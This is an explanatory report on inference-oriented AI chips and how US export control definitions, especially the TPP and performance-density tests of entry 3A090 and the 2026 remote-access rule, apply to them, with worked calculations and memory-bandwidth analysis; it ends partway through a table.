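# Inference-only and fixed-function AI chips under compute-based coverage rules

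## Inference chips and the rules that decide which chips count

An inference chip is a processor designed or sold for inference, which means running an artificial intelligence model that has already been trained. When a person sends a chatbot a question, for example, chips in a data centre run the model to compute the reply. During training, a developer passes enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs are good enough to use. Inference does not change the weights.

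Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the same chips can do both. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and its rules identify those chips mainly by how much arithmetic they can perform per second. That measure does not distinguish training from inference. Chip designers have begun to build processors that do little besides inference, including some whose circuits suit only one family of models, or only one model.

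The commercial reason for such chips is to reduce the cost of serving users. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a paper on inference hardware, cites an early 2023 estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run on about 30,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Demand has grown a great deal since. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that cloud providers had ordered 3.6 million of its newer Blackwell chips, and Zhang and colleagues expect a significant fraction of them to serve language models.

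### How a model answers a prompt

Suppose a user types "Name the longest river in France." and the model answers "The Loire." Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and full stop is one token, the prompt has seven tokens and the answer has three. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes all seven prompt tokens in parallel. This pass through the model produces the first token of the answer, "The", and a store of intermediate results called the key-value cache. The second phase, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the cache, to produce "Loire", and once more to produce the final full stop.

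A three-token answer takes only two decode passes, but a 500-token answer takes 499. In a conventional model, each pass moves all the weights to produce one more token for a given user. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on the chip's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, while prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates.

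Zhang and colleagues simulated Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, running BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights. Cutting the simulated chip's memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill take only 17% longer, and halving its computing capacity made decode take only 22% longer. A chip with plenty of both resources therefore leaves one of them partly idle at each stage. These percentages are for one older model with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and would differ for other models and workloads.

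Operators have responded by running the two stages on separate machines. One group does prefill and sends the cache over a network to another group, which does decode. Nvidia's Dynamo software and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's serving system both work this way. This separation means the two groups can use different chips.

### The memory on and beside the chip

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and GDDR is a fast type of DRAM that graphics cards use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor, which lets far more data move between them at once. SRAM sits on the processor die itself and is faster still, but it takes up so much room per byte that chips have little of it. AMD's MI300X, for example, has 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and 256 megabytes of on-chip cache, a ratio of roughly 750 to one.

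The table's figures come from Zhang and colleagues and from *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Bandwidth is in terabytes per second (TB/s).

| Chip | Main memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nvidia B200 | HBM | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | Zhang and colleagues |
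| Nvidia R200 | HBM | 288 GB | 20.5 TB/s | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | GDDR7 | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | Patel and colleagues |
| Groq accelerator | SRAM | Small; large models need many chips | Up to 80 TB/s | Zhang and colleagues |

HBM is the usual compromise, because a handful of chips can hold a large model and still read it quickly. However, Patel and colleagues estimate that GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte, and they name HBM as the largest single component cost in the package of Nvidia's GB300. Groq, which designs inference chips, uses SRAM instead. Its SRAM is about 24 times as fast as the H100's HBM, but each model needs a large number of chips.

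### From general GPUs to chips with one model built in

AI chips differ in how many kinds of work they can do. The most flexible are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Programmers can make a GPU run nearly any parallel calculation, from weather simulation to graphics. The H100 also has 528 units that only multiply matrices. Most language models run on GPUs or Google's comparable chips, TPUs, so much of the world's inference runs on hardware that could train models equally well.

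A programmable inference accelerator is less flexible than a general-purpose chip. Customers can load different models onto Groq's chip, for example, but its memory and circuits are best suited to producing answers quickly for a small number of users at a time.

A transformer-only chip goes further by building the transformer's structure into its circuits and omitting hardware that only other kinds of model would need. The transformer is the design behind most modern language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It alternates between relating each token to the tokens before it and processing each token through a further network. The chip's designer is betting that this pattern will last. The chip still accepts new weights, as long as they belong to a transformer. Etched, an American start-up, has announced a transformer-only chip called Sohu.

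The most specialized inference chips, such as the HC1 from the start-up Taalas, have a model's weights built into the silicon. The factory fixes the model when it makes the chip, so a customer who wants a different model needs a different chip.

A chip's flexibility is different from its balance, meaning how much arithmetic it has for each unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025 for prefill, has about 60% of the R200's arithmetic speed and about a tenth of its bandwidth, but it is still a GPU. Zhang and colleagues propose one chip for prefill and another for decode, so far only in simulation. They deliberately let each chip run the other stage, because workloads change over the years that a data centre keeps its hardware. "Inference-only" often describes what a chip is good at or how its maker sells it. Only chips towards the fixed end of the range are limited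 to inference by their circuits.

### Why regulators prefer a number

Any rule about AI chips needs a coverage definition, which is a test for deciding which chips the rule applies to. The rule may require an export licence, a report or a piece of security hardware, but a chip outside the definition is exempt, however useful it is.

Entry 3A090 of the American export control list defines which chips count, and a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, created both entries in October 2022 and rewrote 3A090 a year later. The main measure in 3A090 is now total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's peak arithmetic speed with the size, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

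If BIS had instead controlled processors for training and exempted those for inference, inspectors would have had to judge a chip's purpose, which they cannot measure. The seller chooses the label, and the buyer can change the use after delivery. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced TPP, BIS notes a similar difficulty. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology at the service of the armed forces, makes it much harder to identify transactions with purely civil uses. That passage concerns military and civil uses, but the difficulty also applies to training and inference, because a data centre full of H100s can train a model one month and serve customers the next.

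Numerical thresholds also need careful drafting. The 2022 version of the rule counted trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that it never defined "operation" and that the industry used the word inconsistently. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP, along with objective criteria for calculating the score. Another commenter asked about router components that reach the threshold. BIS answered that it had not intended to cover telecommunications equipment, so the kind of product still matters alongside the score. Entry 3A090 also applies to the performance of a single chip, which is important for a design like Groq's that gets its capacity from many chips working together.

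A chip's designer writes its datasheet and so supplies the number used to classify the chip. US rules partly address this with a presumption, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. When a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer without approved or authorised status, the rules presume that the chips belong in the most restricted part of 3A090 and that the designer intends them for data centres. The factory or the packaging company then has to overcome the presumption, and a November 2026 rule narrowed the ways of doing so.

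A chip's purpose still matters in some parts of the law. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the 2023 rule left out certain chips that are not for data centres, including some high-end gaming chips. More recently, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for covered chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this requirement does not extend to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Exceptions like this one take a lot of work to enforce, because somebody has to establish what the data centre is running and keep checking. Morrison Foerster points out that the new control also applies when a chip's use changes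 after the original export.

The compute threshold seems to reflect concern mainly about training, judging by how BIS justified its 2023 revision. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency as widening the definition to reach chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The same BIS rule also describes China as seeking advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models. Deployment means inference, so a chip that cannot train anything can still fall within the government's concern. It is much less clear that a count of arithmetic operations is a good guide to how well a chip can run a deployed model, because so much of decode depends on memory.

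### Why governance proposals reuse the export definition

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the usual case for regulating AI through its hardware. Large computing sites use so much power that they are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and arithmetic can be counted, unlike the quality of data or of an algorithm. But he also points out that existing controls work only if someone can check where a chip goes after its sale and what its owner does with it, and export rules alone provide no way to check either. Governance features, which are functions inside a chip that support oversight, would fill part of that gap. The best-known proposal is location verification.

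A law that requires such features must define which chips it covers, and the simplest way is to borrow an existing definition. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every "covered integrated circuit product" before export. It defines those products as chips and computers under export control entries 3A090 and 4A090, two related entries, or any successor or substantially similar entry. The bill contains no performance threshold of its own and does not mention training or inference.

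The bill has a real chance of becoming law in some form. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating revised language and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. The definition and other details could still change.

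The November 2026 data-centre rule also takes its list of chips from 3A090 and 4A090, leaving out the part of 3A090 that covers HBM as a separate product. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments, and using the same list is the obvious way to do that.

Borrowing the definition from the export control list has several advantages. Exporters have already classified their products against the list, BIS already has staff who revise it, and the wording about successor entries means Congress doesn't have to pass a new law each time the thresholds change. Under a separate definition, the same shipment could also fall under one regime but not the other, which could lead to more paperwork and disputes.

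The drawback is that the export definition was written for a different decision. It identifies the chips that foreign buyers should not obtain without permission, whereas a requirement for governance features concerns which chips should be traceable, or open to some other form of oversight, wherever they are. The two groups may overlap heavily but could still differ. A chip with modest arithmetic performance and fast memory could fall below the threshold, be exported in large numbers for that reason, and carry no location check. A chip that can run only one harmless model could score high enough to need a location check. If BIS changes the threshold for trade reasons, the set of chips subject to the security requirement also changes.

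Inference chips range from lopsided GPUs like the Rubin CPX to chips with a single model built into their circuits. The remaining questions are which of these chips count under the rules and whether that should decide which ones carry governance features.

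## How processing performance is calculated and which inference chips cross the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February 2025 correction, reprints all of entry 3A090, including the formula for TPP and the thresholds. BIS has since revised the entry's presumption about chips from foundries, but the National Law Review's (2026) account of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to the performance thresholds.

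### The formula for TPP

TPP counts multiply-accumulate operations. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this figure because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits.

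Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip can reach that speed only with sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern and the hardware skips them. BIS uses the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip must process every number. That speed is half as high, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

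Several other notes affect the result:

- The speed is the theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes that it is the highest value the manufacturer claims. A chip that reaches only 40% of its peak on real models still gets the full score.
- If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that produces the highest TPP decides its classification.
- The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit number, the operation counts as 8-bit. The size of the running total makes no difference.
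- A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies in one package, for example, and both contribute to its TPP of 36,000.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and have been used in most advanced chips since roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. HBM stacks do not count because they are memory dies. SRAM on the logic die does count, so filling a large die with SRAM lowers the chip's performance density.

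### The four thresholds

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of these four tests.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip can reach 4,800 with 600 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. BIS gives both examples in its notes. At 4 bits, a chip would need 1,200 trillion.

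Together, the tests can cover a data-centre chip with a TPP well below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 falls outside the rule only if its logic dies cover more than about 750 square millimetres. At 2,400 the stricter density test in b.1 applies, and the chip needs more than 1,500 square millimetres. Current lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so a data-centre chip with one advanced logic die has a practical ceiling just under 2,400. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368. Using two dies of 800 square millimetres each would raise the ceiling only to 2,560.

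The difference between paragraphs a and b affects how a company can export the chip. Under the February 2025 text, a data-centre chip in 3A090.b may qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which involves telling BIS about a shipment in advance. A data-centre chip in 3A090.a does not qualify. (The exception has conditions of its own, and it does not apply to every destination or every later control.)

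### Application-specific chips and the missing inference exemption

Entry 3A090 explicitly covers application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular job. Note 3 lists them with GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and "text processors", among others. A company therefore cannot take its chip outside the entry by showing that it is not a GPU or that its circuits suit only language models.

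The entry has no exemption for inference chips either, and the words "inference" and "training" don't appear in it. A chip that multiplies and accumulates fast enough is covered, even if it has no hardware for adjusting a model's weights.

Note 2 exempts a chip from paragraphs a and b if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Nvidia's L4, a low-power data-centre card for inference and video, uses the same AD104 die as the GeForce RTX 4070, a gaming card. Both cards have a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 and a density above 5.92. Paragraph a.2 covers the L4, but Note 2 exempts the RTX 4070, even though a buyer could run a language model on it.

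The exemption does not apply above 4,800, although a chip for other markets may qualify for a licence exception. The way an inference chip is marketed can therefore determine whether the rules cover it, but only below that threshold.

### Why BIS replaced the interconnect test in 2023

The first version of 3A090, which BIS brought into force in October 2022, covered chips that both scored 4,800 or more on an earlier version of the same calculation and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results, so fast connections seemed a reasonable way to identify chips suited to that work.

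But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering a chip's performance on just one. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market. The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed, and therefore its TPP of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16), but its connection speed was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Buyers in China could still train models on the A800, though somewhat less efficiently when they used many chips together.

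In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 under a.1. Buyers could still get around the rule by obtaining the same total computing power from chips that each scored below 4,800. Three L4s, for example, have a combined TPP of about 5,800. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the density threshold as a response to this problem, quoting the concern about buyers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

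Density is a sensible measure for this purpose because splitting a large chip into smaller ones barely changes it. If a designer cuts a die of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 6,000 into three equal parts, each part has a TPP of 2,000, but the density is still 7.5. All three would fall under a.2. The threshold of 5.92 also corresponds to a recognisable chip: one that just reaches 4,800 on a die of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that a foundry can make. (This is an observation about the numbers. BIS may have chosen them for other reasons.)

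The density test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. Splitting the same die into four would give chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, which neither paragraph covers at any density. A buyer would then need more chips, boards and connections to reach the same total TPP. BIS presumably judged this inconvenient enough to accept the gap, since a lower floor would have covered many more ordinary processors.

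Paragraph b covers chips somewhat below the main thresholds. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that require prior notification and may face restrictions later. The notification requirement lets BIS learn about a shipment without automatically refusing it.

BIS also wanted a simpler rule. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed, but it cited the new text of 3A090 as an example of how it had simplified the calculations companies had to make (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

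The change was significant for inference chips, many of which have slow connections because they can often do useful work alone or in small groups. The L4 communicates through an ordinary server slot at 64 gigabytes per second and scores less than half of 4,800, so it met neither of the 2022 conditions, but it has met a.2 since the 2023 revision. Nvidia's Rubin CPX would probably have fallen outside the 2022 rule too, despite its very high arithmetic speed, because it also relies on a server's standard connections.

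### Six inference products

The table applies the formula to six products that their makers sell or use mainly for inference. The speeds and die areas are commonly quoted figures that still need checking against the makers' current datasheets. The results are worked examples, not legal classifications.

| Product | Dense speed (trillions per second) × bits | TPP | Logic die area | Density | Result |
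|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 242.5 × 8 | 1,940 | About 295 mm² | 6.6 | a.2 |
| AWS Inferentia2 | 380 × 8 | 3,040 | Unknown | Unknown | a.2 or b.1 |
| Groq's first LPU | 750 × 8 | 6,000 | About 725 mm² | 8.3 | a.1 |
| Google TPU 8i | 600 × 8 would be enough for a.1 | Not calculated | Not needed for a.1 | Not needed for a.1 | Very probably a.1 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 | Not needed | Not needed | a.1 |
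| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 20,000 × 4 | 80,000 | Not needed | Not needed | a.1 |

All six probably fall under 3A090, four on TPP alone. The L4 is the only one whose classification clearly depends on density. Its TPP is 40% of the main threshold, but its die is small, which makes its density high. If Nvidia spread the same circuits over 328 square millimetres, the density would drop below 5.92, but the chip would then meet b.2. The L4 would fall outside 3A090 only if its die were larger than about 606 square millimetres, more than twice its actual size. Each wafer would then yield fewer than half as many chips, with no gain in performance.

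Inferentia2 is the second inference chip from Amazon, which rents it to customers through its cloud service, AWS. Amazon does not seem to have published the die area, so it is unclear which paragraph the chip falls under, if any. A logic area of up to about 513 square millimetres would put it in a.2, and an area between that and 1,900 would put it in b.1. It would fall outside both paragraphs only if it had more than 1,900 square millimetres of advanced logic, which is more than two dies of the largest possible size. The die area therefore affects which licence exceptions are available, but probably not whether the chip is covered.

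A second uncertainty about Inferentia2 comes from a number format called TF32. Software stores a TF32 number in 32 bits, but the multiplication uses only 19 of them. If the chip runs TF32 as fast as its 16-bit formats, at 190 trillion operations per second, its score is 3,610 counting 19 bits and 6,080 counting 32. The higher score would put the chip in a.1. The entry defines bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, so 19 seems to be the right count, but it does not mention TF32.

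Groq's first language processing unit (LPU) crosses the main threshold because of its 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits it performs about 188 trillion operations per second, which would give it a TPP of 3,008 and a density of about 4.1 and place it in b.1. At 8 bits it runs four times as fast, which doubles its TPP and moves it to a.1.

A chip like Groq's could still avoid coverage with a modest reduction in arithmetic performance. If a designer kept a die of 725 square millimetres and all its SRAM but cut the TPP to 2,300, the density would be 3.17, just under the limit in b.2, and neither paragraph a nor paragraph b would apply. The SRAM could be as fast as before. Since decode depends mainly on reading memory, the chip might lose little speed for a single user.

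For the TPU 8i, the inference version of Google's eighth-generation TPU, the table shows only the speed at which a.1 would cover it. Google's previous generation, Ironwood, performs about 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 37,000. The TPU 8i would have to run at less than about an eighth of that speed to keep its TPP below 4,800. Google would be unlikely to build a chip that slow for its largest models.

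Microsoft advertises more than 10,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits for the Maia 200, so its processing performance is at least 40,000. Nvidia advertises 30,000 trillion for the Rubin CPX, but the table uses the lower dense figure of 20,000 trillion. Both chips are so far above the 4,800 threshold that their exact speeds don't affect the result.

The classification affects Amazon, Google and Microsoft even though they use many of their chips in their own data centres. If Microsoft ships a Maia 200 to its own site in another country, it is exporting a chip that falls under 3A090.

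### What low-precision formats do to the score

Inference usually tolerates less precise numbers than training does. Developers often train a model with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, then compress it to 8 or 4 bits for users. Chip designers have added faster low-precision circuits for this purpose, so multiplying by bit length might seem to give inference chips low scores.

In many cases, the number format doesn't change a chip's TPP, because a circuit can often process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is 15,832 in both formats.

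A chip's TPP is higher at a lower precision if halving the bit length more than doubles its speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for its successor, the B300. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, both of which give 36,000. Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed to about 13,500 trillion in the B300 but left the 8-bit speed roughly unchanged. The B300's score is 50% higher because of this improvement, which helps inference more than most training.

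Because the calculation multiplies by bit length, a chip with only low-precision circuits needs a great many of them to reach the threshold. A hypothetical chip that performed 1,100 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and none at higher precision, would have a TPP of 4,400, which is below the a.1 threshold. It could run a compressed model quickly but would be poorly suited to conventional training. It would still need an implausibly large logic area to avoid the density tests.

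Some compression has no effect on TPP. A developer can store a model's weights as 4-bit numbers and have the chip expand them to 16 bits just before each multiplication. The chip then reads a quarter as many bytes of weights for each token, which can make decode much faster. Its TPP stays the same because the multiplication still uses 16-bit inputs.

### The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to individual chips. The data-centre rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds up the scores of many chips. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing hardware.

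The licence requirement applies once an exporter knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The National Law Review notes that the text does not cover data centres in the United States, because installing a chip there does not involve an export.

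An H100 has a processing performance of 15,832, so access to 757 of them totals 11,984,824, which is within the limit of 12,000,000. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656 and exceeds the limit. Housing 758 H100s takes 95 servers with eight chips each. The National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the limit.

This is a fairly low limit for a commercial data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. But that allowance applied to shipments to a customer, while the new limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use.

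A large data centre can therefore stay under the limit if it rents only a small part of its capacity to those companies. Suppose a site in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s. If Chinese customers have access to 500 of them, the total is about 7.9 million, which is below the limit, but access to 800 would bring it to about 12.7 million, which is above it. Moving some of the chips to another building does not lower the total if the sites operate as a single pool. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, the rule adds together "linked data centers", including those with only digital links.

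A data centre that stays below 12 million TPP can still be subject to controls. BIS interprets an older rule, from 2023, as covering exports on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. Under that interpretation, a site with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to such a company could need a licence, even though it provides the company with only about 950,000 TPP.

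To apply the limit, a chip seller has to find out who rents computing power from its customer and how much. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

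The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

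### Which chips enter the sum

The new licence requirement applies to the chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, to other products that contain such chips (covered in related ".z" paragraphs), and to associated software and technology. Chips outside these categories do not need a licence under this control, however many the exporter ships.

It is unclear whether such chips count towards the 12 million. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, which suggests that only covered hardware counts. The National Law Review describes it more loosely as the sum across all the chips in a group.

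The difference could matter for a mixed data centre. If a Chinese company has access to 700 H100s and 10,000 small inference chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, the H100s have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million and the small chips 15 million. On WilmerHale's reading, chips outside 3A090 do not count, so the total is 11.1 million and the new control does not apply. On the looser reading, the total is 26.1 million, and the data centre could not receive more H100s without a licence. WilmerHale's reading seems more likely to be right, because it fits a rule about covered items and because an exporter would otherwise have to count every ordinary processor in the building.

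Inference chips that fall under 3A090 count in full. The limit applies whether or not Chinese companies use the chips for training, although BIS presents the rule as an obstacle to their training advanced models. Holland & Knight quote BIS as extending the control to some indirect arrangements, such as a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", BIS's current term for advanced AI, and D:5 is the group of arms-embargoed countries. Serving a finished model to a Chinese company can therefore bring a data centre under the rule, even if that company never rents a chip.

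The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which BIS regards as less of a threat to national security. According to Holland & Knight, a qualifying tool must have no purpose or use other than ordering, filtering or recommending commercial goods, services and content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the computing power must serve no other purpose. An online shop could use the exclusion for a system that chooses which shoes to show a customer. According to WilmerHale, the definition leaves out anything that generates new content, so the same system would not qualify if it also wrote descriptions of the shoes.

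The exclusion depends on the application and does not distinguish inference from training. A chatbot does not qualify even if the data centre runs only inference. A recommender system appears to qualify while it is running, and perhaps also while its owner is training it, because the definition concerns the tool's purpose.

Aggregate TPP counts only arithmetic performance, so very different collections of inference hardware can have the same total. The next table shows how many chips of each of four types it takes to exceed 12 million, along with their combined memory bandwidth and capacity. The L4 and Groq rows again rely on commonly quoted specifications.

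| Chip | TPP | Chips needed | Combined bandwidth | Combined memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,539 TB/s | 60.6 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2,672 TB/s | 62.1 TB |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,940 | 6,186 | 1,856 TB/s | 148 TB |
| Groq's first LPU | 6,000 | 2,001 | 160,080 TB/s | 0.46 TB |

The Groq chips read their memory about 63 times as fast as the H100s but hold less than 1% as much data. The H100s could therefore hold much larger models or serve many more people at once.

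## Why memory bandwidth limits the speed of text generation

Total processing performance measures how fast a chip could calculate if its data were always available. During decode, data usually arrives from memory too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model, which Akash Network, a cloud computing marketplace, traces to a 2009 paper by Williams, Waterman and Patterson.

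### The roofline model

Any task on a chip involves a number of arithmetic operations and a number of bytes that have to travel between the memory and the arithmetic units. A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the shortest possible time:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Dividing the number of operations by this time gives the highest speed that the chip can reach on the task:

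attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards and then goes flat, hence the name "roofline".

*What is your GPU*, from the research institute imec, gives the example of adding two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers each. The chip does a billion additions but moves six billion bytes, four billion to read the lists and two billion to write the answer. The intensity is one sixth of an operation per byte. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can do at most 0.56 trillion of these additions per second, less than a thousandth of its peak speed for matrix operations.

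The slope meets the flat part at the chip's balance point, which is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits tasks that perform fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits tasks that perform more. The H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the 2023 thresholds. It performs 148 trillion operations per second and moves 4.0 terabytes per second, so its balance point is 37.

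The next table compares six chips. The figures for the A100, H100, H200 and B200 come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and those for Groq's chip from *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026).

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | Bandwidth | Balance point (operations per byte) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 TB/s | 156 | 4,992 |
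| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 TB/s | 206 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8 TB/s | 281 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 TB/s | 37 | 2,368 |
| Groq's first LPU | 188 | 80 TB/s | 2.4 | 6,000 |

The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so the two chips have the same TPP. The H200's memory bandwidth is 43% higher, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the upgrade as aimed at decode.

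Balance points vary a little between versions of a chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for the H100 NVL, which has faster memory and slower arithmetic than the standard H100. Balance points also depend on the number format. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives 8-bit values of 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20, twice their 16-bit values.

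### One user and a model with 70 billion weights

A decode pass performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so decoding for a single user has an intensity of about one operation per byte, far below the balance point of either the H100 or the H20.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. It does not fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory, or on one H20, which has 96 GB, but two chips of either kind can hold it. Each chip then stores 70 GB of weights and has to read all of them for every token:

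- Two H100s need 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds per token, or 48 tokens per second.
- Two H20s need 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds per token, or 57 tokens per second.

The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds on the H100s and 0.47 milliseconds on the H20s, so it hardly matters that the H20 calculates at 15% of the H100's speed. The H20s generate text 19% faster, which matches their advantage in memory bandwidth. If the operator compresses the weights to 8 bits, the model fits on a single chip of either kind and the times per token stay the same.

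These are best-case figures because they leave out the key-value cache, communication between the two chips and the time software takes to start each operation.

Prefill gives the opposite result. *How fast can an LLM go?* counts about 145 trillion operations to process a 1,024-token prompt with a model of this size. The chips read each weight once and use it for all 1,024 tokens, so the intensity is around 1,000 operations per byte. At peak speed, two H100s would take 73 milliseconds and two H20s would take 490 milliseconds.

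The better chip for a whole request therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. *SPAD*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses two sets of request records from Microsoft. The median coding request has a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 13, while the median conversation has a prompt of 1,020 and an answer of 129. The table shows the best-case times for these two requests and for an invented one with a much longer answer.

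| Request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Two H100s | Two H20s |
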